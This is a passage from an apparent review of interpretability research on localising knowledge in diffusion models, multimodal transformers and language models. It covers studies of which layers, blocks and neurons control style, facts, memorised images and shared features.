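Not all text-to-image models have the single site. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in two newer models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. They suggest that it appears only when a model uses a single CLIP text encoder. SD-XL combines two encoders, and DeepFloyd's encoder reads in both directions. The UNets also differed. Only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL's UNet could restore an attribute, and no layer in DeepFloyd's had a strong effect.

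In the 2024 study, the researchers therefore gave a few adjacent cross-attention layers the vectors for a different prompt instead, such as one for a painting that doesn't name Van Gogh, while all the other layers received the original prompt's vectors. They looked for the smallest group of layers that changed the picture as intended. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers controlled style, and another two controlled both objects and facts. In SD-XL, three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt, and different layers controlled the results for the British monarch and the American president.

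Tracing found knowledge spread through the UNet of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with most cross-attention layers playing little role. Swapping prompts in the same network located control of style in two cross-attention layers. Both results can be true, because tracing tests whether a layer is enough to bring the style back, while swapping tests whether the style survives when certain layers never receive the artist's name. But swapping can only show where the name enters the UNet. It would give the same result whether the knowledge of brushwork was in those two layers or in every layer after them.

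The facts in these tests are real triples that link two things by a relation, since a picture of "the president of the United States" has to show a particular person. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same layers controlled these facts and objects, so at the coarse level of layers, such links were no harder to localise than categories.

### Diffusion models built from transformers

Many recent image generators replace the UNet with a transformer. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, FLUX, which has 57, and SANA, which has 10. They measured the size of the vector that each block's attention carries from a phrase such as "Albert Einstein" to the picture's positions. They ranked the blocks by this size, then gave the top ones a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman".

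SANA's knowledge was concentrated in a small set of blocks, while PixArt-α's was more spread out. All three models are text-to-image transformers, so that general architecture alone doesn't determine how concentrated the knowledge is. The models also differ in size, text encoder and training, and Zarei and colleagues did not vary these separately.

Some kinds of knowledge were more localised than others within a single model. In FLUX, giving the top blocks a neutral prompt removed landmarks, celebrities and copyrighted characters much more effectively than animals. The Eiffel Tower was less spread out than a black panther, so particular things are not always harder to localise than general categories. One possible reason is that animals are common in pictures, so an image generator may have many redundant ways to draw them.

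The number of blocks involved also varied between artists. In PixArt-α, using neutral prompts in four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested, but removing Van Gogh's style took about 12 blocks. An average over artists would hide this variation, as averages over facts hid the variation between facts in GPT-2 XL.

The ranking is useful but not optimal. In a test on PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues compared their six highest-ranked blocks with the best run of six neighbouring blocks, found by trying every run. Their blocks reduced a measure of style similarity by 0.070, and the best run reduced it by 0.081. They also removed a style by retraining only five located blocks, which worked about as well as retraining the whole model and did less harm to other content. This comparison shows the advantage of changing fewer blocks, but not that the located five are better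 than five others.

### What counts as a neuron in a diffusion model

These studies locate layers or blocks. Others claim to find neurons, but they use "neuron" to mean something other than a hidden coordinate of a feed-forward layer.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, call a single weight a neuron. They start with a few photographs of a subject, such as someone's cat, and measure how badly Stable Diffusion reproduces it. If θ is a weight and *L* is this error (with a term that protects the model's other abilities), they select weights for which

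$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} > 0$$

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 gives a product of 0.1, so shrinking the weight slightly would reduce the error. The method calculates this product at several points between the weight and zero, and selects weights whose products add up to more than a threshold. Setting the selected weights to zero makes the cat appear in new pictures.

Unlike the tree units, these "concept neurons" add their concept when set to zero. The original model was probably never trained on images of this cat, so it can't have stored the cat in these weights. *Cones* shows that a sparse change can write a new subject into a model, much as FiNE wrote facts through random neurons.

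In the 2024 study, Basu and colleagues compared the key and value vectors in cross-attention for prompts with and without an artist's style. A prompt token's key affects how much attention the token receives, and its value is the information the token passes on. In the controlling layers, the researchers switched off the 50 or 100 coordinates, out of 1,280, that differed most between the two kinds of prompt. The style faded, but the pictures got worse as more coordinates were switched off. The researchers suggest that these coordinates also carry other visual attributes. Fifty of 1,280 is 3.9%, the same share as 20 of 512 units in the GAN.

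#### Memorised pictures

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly. Such a picture is more like a stored fact than an object such as a tree is, because a specific caption brings up a specific picture. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons responsible, using 500 captions that trigger these copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

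Given a memorised caption, the model produces nearly the same picture whatever random noise it starts from. So Hintersdorf and colleagues scored memorisation by how similar the first denoising step was across different starting noises. For each caption, they found value coordinates with activations at least five standard deviations from normal and set them to zero. If the score stayed high, they lowered the threshold and added more coordinates. Once the score had fallen to a normal level, they switched the coordinates back on, first by layer and then individually, and kept only those that brought the copying back.

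For most of the pictures, only a few neurons remained, and often just one. This is striking for a detailed picture, and surprising for a value vector because no nonlinearity acts on a value before the layer's output matrix. Rotating the values within an attention head would change nothing if the output matrix rotated to match, so the usual reason for expecting the neurons' axes to be special doesn't apply.

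The small numbers partly reflect how the search works. Suppose copying a picture requires both neurons *a* and *b* to be active. With both off, switching *a* back on doesn't restore the copying, so the procedure drops *a* from the list and leaves it on. Switching *b* back on then restores the copying, so *b* stays on the list. The method reports one neuron, although the copying needs two. It finds a small set of neurons that is enough to stop the copying when switched off, which may be much smaller than the set that does the copying.

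Similarly, Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the UNet, such as its convolutional layers, then carry it out. Deactivating neurons in those convolutional layers did not stop the copying. As with entity cells, access to content can depend on one neuron while the content is elsewhere.

*Finding DoRI* (2025) goes further and disputes that memorisation is local at all. It reports that pruning weights or neurons fails to remove memorised pictures, at least without damaging the model's other output. The text vectors that trigger a single picture are widely scattered, so a model that no longer reproduces the picture from its original caption may still do so from a different vector. These vectors can also produce different activations, and different pruning methods select inconsistent sets of weights for the same picture.

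Chen and colleagues found the same problem when they reworded facts. It may therefore arise whenever someone looks for a specific memory through a single prompt, and it isn't specific to text, language models or links between words. *Finding DoRI* reports that adversarial fine-tuning, which doesn't assume that a memory is in one place, removes memories more robustly.

### Transformers that take pictures as input

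*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes an experiment by Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), who connected an image encoder to a transformer trained only on text. They used a single linear layer and left the transformer's weights unchanged. In the deeper layers they found "multimodal neurons" that turn visual representations into matching words. These neurons responded systematically to particular visual concepts and causally affected the model's captions.

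Training on text alone can therefore produce neurons with clear, general meanings, which are more like the tree units than like neurons for single facts. But a neuron late in the network may do no more than promote the word "dog" whenever a dog is the subject, as the "say Austin" neurons promoted "Austin", so finding one doesn't show that knowledge about dogs is stored in it.

*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) applied causal tracing to models that answer questions about pictures, and found the largest effects in LLaVA's early and middle layers. Adding noise, the ordinary method, worked poorly because a picture takes up 576 tokens in LLaVA, and corrupting them all did so much damage that restoring a layer recovered little. The paper replaced tokens instead. This change of method can affect the result, so LLaVA's layers can't be compared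 directly with those found by adding noise in GPT-2 XL. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes causal tracing in multimodal models as relatively limited.

### Neurons that recur in different models

The fairest comparison would apply the same test to neurons in both kinds of model. The closest approach is to search for neurons that recur in separately trained networks. If two networks each have a neuron that is active on the same inputs, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

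*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared units in a GAN with units in other vision models on 1,600 generated pictures. Two units counted as a match if each was among the other's five nearest neighbours. Some GAN units, including units for concepts such as faces, had counterparts in every model. Adversarial training can't be the only source of such units if networks trained in other ways have them too.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Across 100 million tokens, between 1% and 5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that was consistently active on the same inputs. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation, but their functions were general. Some switch off attention heads, some change how certain the model is about the next word, and some promote or suppress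 a whole set of words. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked such neurons during training and found that over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the model's loss, but none of these findings suggests that they hold individual facts.

The 1% to 5% can't be compared with a figure for GANs. The GPT-2 models shared a design and training data, which makes matches easier to find, while *Rosetta Neurons* required matches between different kinds of network. The two studies also used different matching rules.

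Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) come closer to a common measurement in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using one matching rule for feed-forward neurons in language models and in vision transformers. Neurons in two models matched if each was the other's most highly correlated neuron in the opposite model. The language models came from four families and were run on about 10 million tokens. For vision, the researchers matched diffusion transformers, which generate pictures, with vision transformers trained to represent pictures, using 50,000 generated pictures.

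In both cases, the number of matched neurons *R* grew with the total number of neurons *N* according to

$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a fiftyfold increase. With α = 0.6, the number of shared neurons would grow about tenfold over that range, so the fraction of neurons that are shared would fall to about a fifth of its initial value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

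Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model based on superposition. They rank features by importance, with feature *r* having importance *r*^(−β) and β above 1. The network has a limited budget for isolating features in neurons of their own, and the budget grows in proportion to *N*. If *s_r* measures how cleanly one neuron isolates feature *r*, the best allocation maximises

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

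where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature gains little. At the best allocation, every feature that receives any budget must gain equally from a little more, so *r*^(−β)/(1 + *s_r*) is the same for all of them. This gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

up to a cut-off rank *r₀*, and zero beyond it. Adding up the budget shows that *r₀* grows as *N*^(1/β). If β = 2, a network with 100 times as many neurons isolates only ten times as many features. The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

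Rare features, such as most individual facts, should therefore remain mixed, as they do in the toy networks. Here the prediction applies to both kinds of network, but Dravid and colleagues did not test facts.

The researchers found that shared neurons were more selective in larger models, but other neurons were not. One shared neuron in Pythia 6.9B responds to JavaScript code. Its activations alone scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect, at picking out JavaScript from code in several languages. Another neuron that responds to JavaScript but had no match scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. JavaScript is a general category, like trees, and a single neuron in a text transformer detects it very well.

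The vision results depend on a language model, GPT-5.4, to classify whether each neuron's 20 most activating pictures showed a single feature. Top pictures can be misleading, and Dravid and colleagues treat these scores as evidence of a trend across many neurons, not as reliable for individual neurons.

### Separating the explanations

The table lists the comparisons that isolate a cause best, including Park and Jo's test of diffusion language models.

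| Comparison | Held roughly constant | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing and prompt swaps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Model and attributes | Method | Many UNet layers with tracing, two adjacent layers with swaps |
| SANA and PixArt-α | Task and kinds of knowledge | Design and training | Concentrated in SANA, more diffuse in PixArt-α |
| Landmarks and animals in FLUX | Model and method | Kind of knowledge | Landmarks more concentrated |
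| Ordinary and diffusion language models | Text, transformer layers and method | Mainly the training objective | The same two sites, with a lower peak in diffusion models |
| Shared neurons in text and vision transformers | Type of layer and matching rule | Data and training | Similar growth with size |

The JavaScript neuron and the similar exponents are evidence that text, like pictures, can produce meaningful neurons. Vision transformers have selective neurons too, so convolution isn't necessary for meaningful neurons. But these results concern what neurons respond to. Dravid and colleagues did not switch off a vision transformer's neurons to see whether an object disappeared, so convolution could still make objects easier to remove with a few units.

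The training objective also seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GAN units have counterparts in networks trained in other ways. The lower peak in diffusion language models suggests that the objective could still affect how concentrated knowledge is.

The kind of knowledge is harder to separate from how often it appears, because trees are both general and common, while the Space Needle's location is both specific and rare. The results from FLUX count against the rule that specific things are always more spread out, but they concern blocks that process a name, not neurons that store an association. The methods also differ, since an image experiment can succeed when a style only fades, while a test of a fact usually requires one exact word.

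Researchers could separate these causes by training two versions of the same transformer, one on text and one on pictures, about invented categories and individuals. They would choose how often each category or individual appears, independently of its type, and then ablate the same number of neurons for each. If common individuals were as easy to remove as common categories, frequency would be the better explanation. If individuals remained harder to remove at every frequency, the kind of knowledge would matter apart from frequency.
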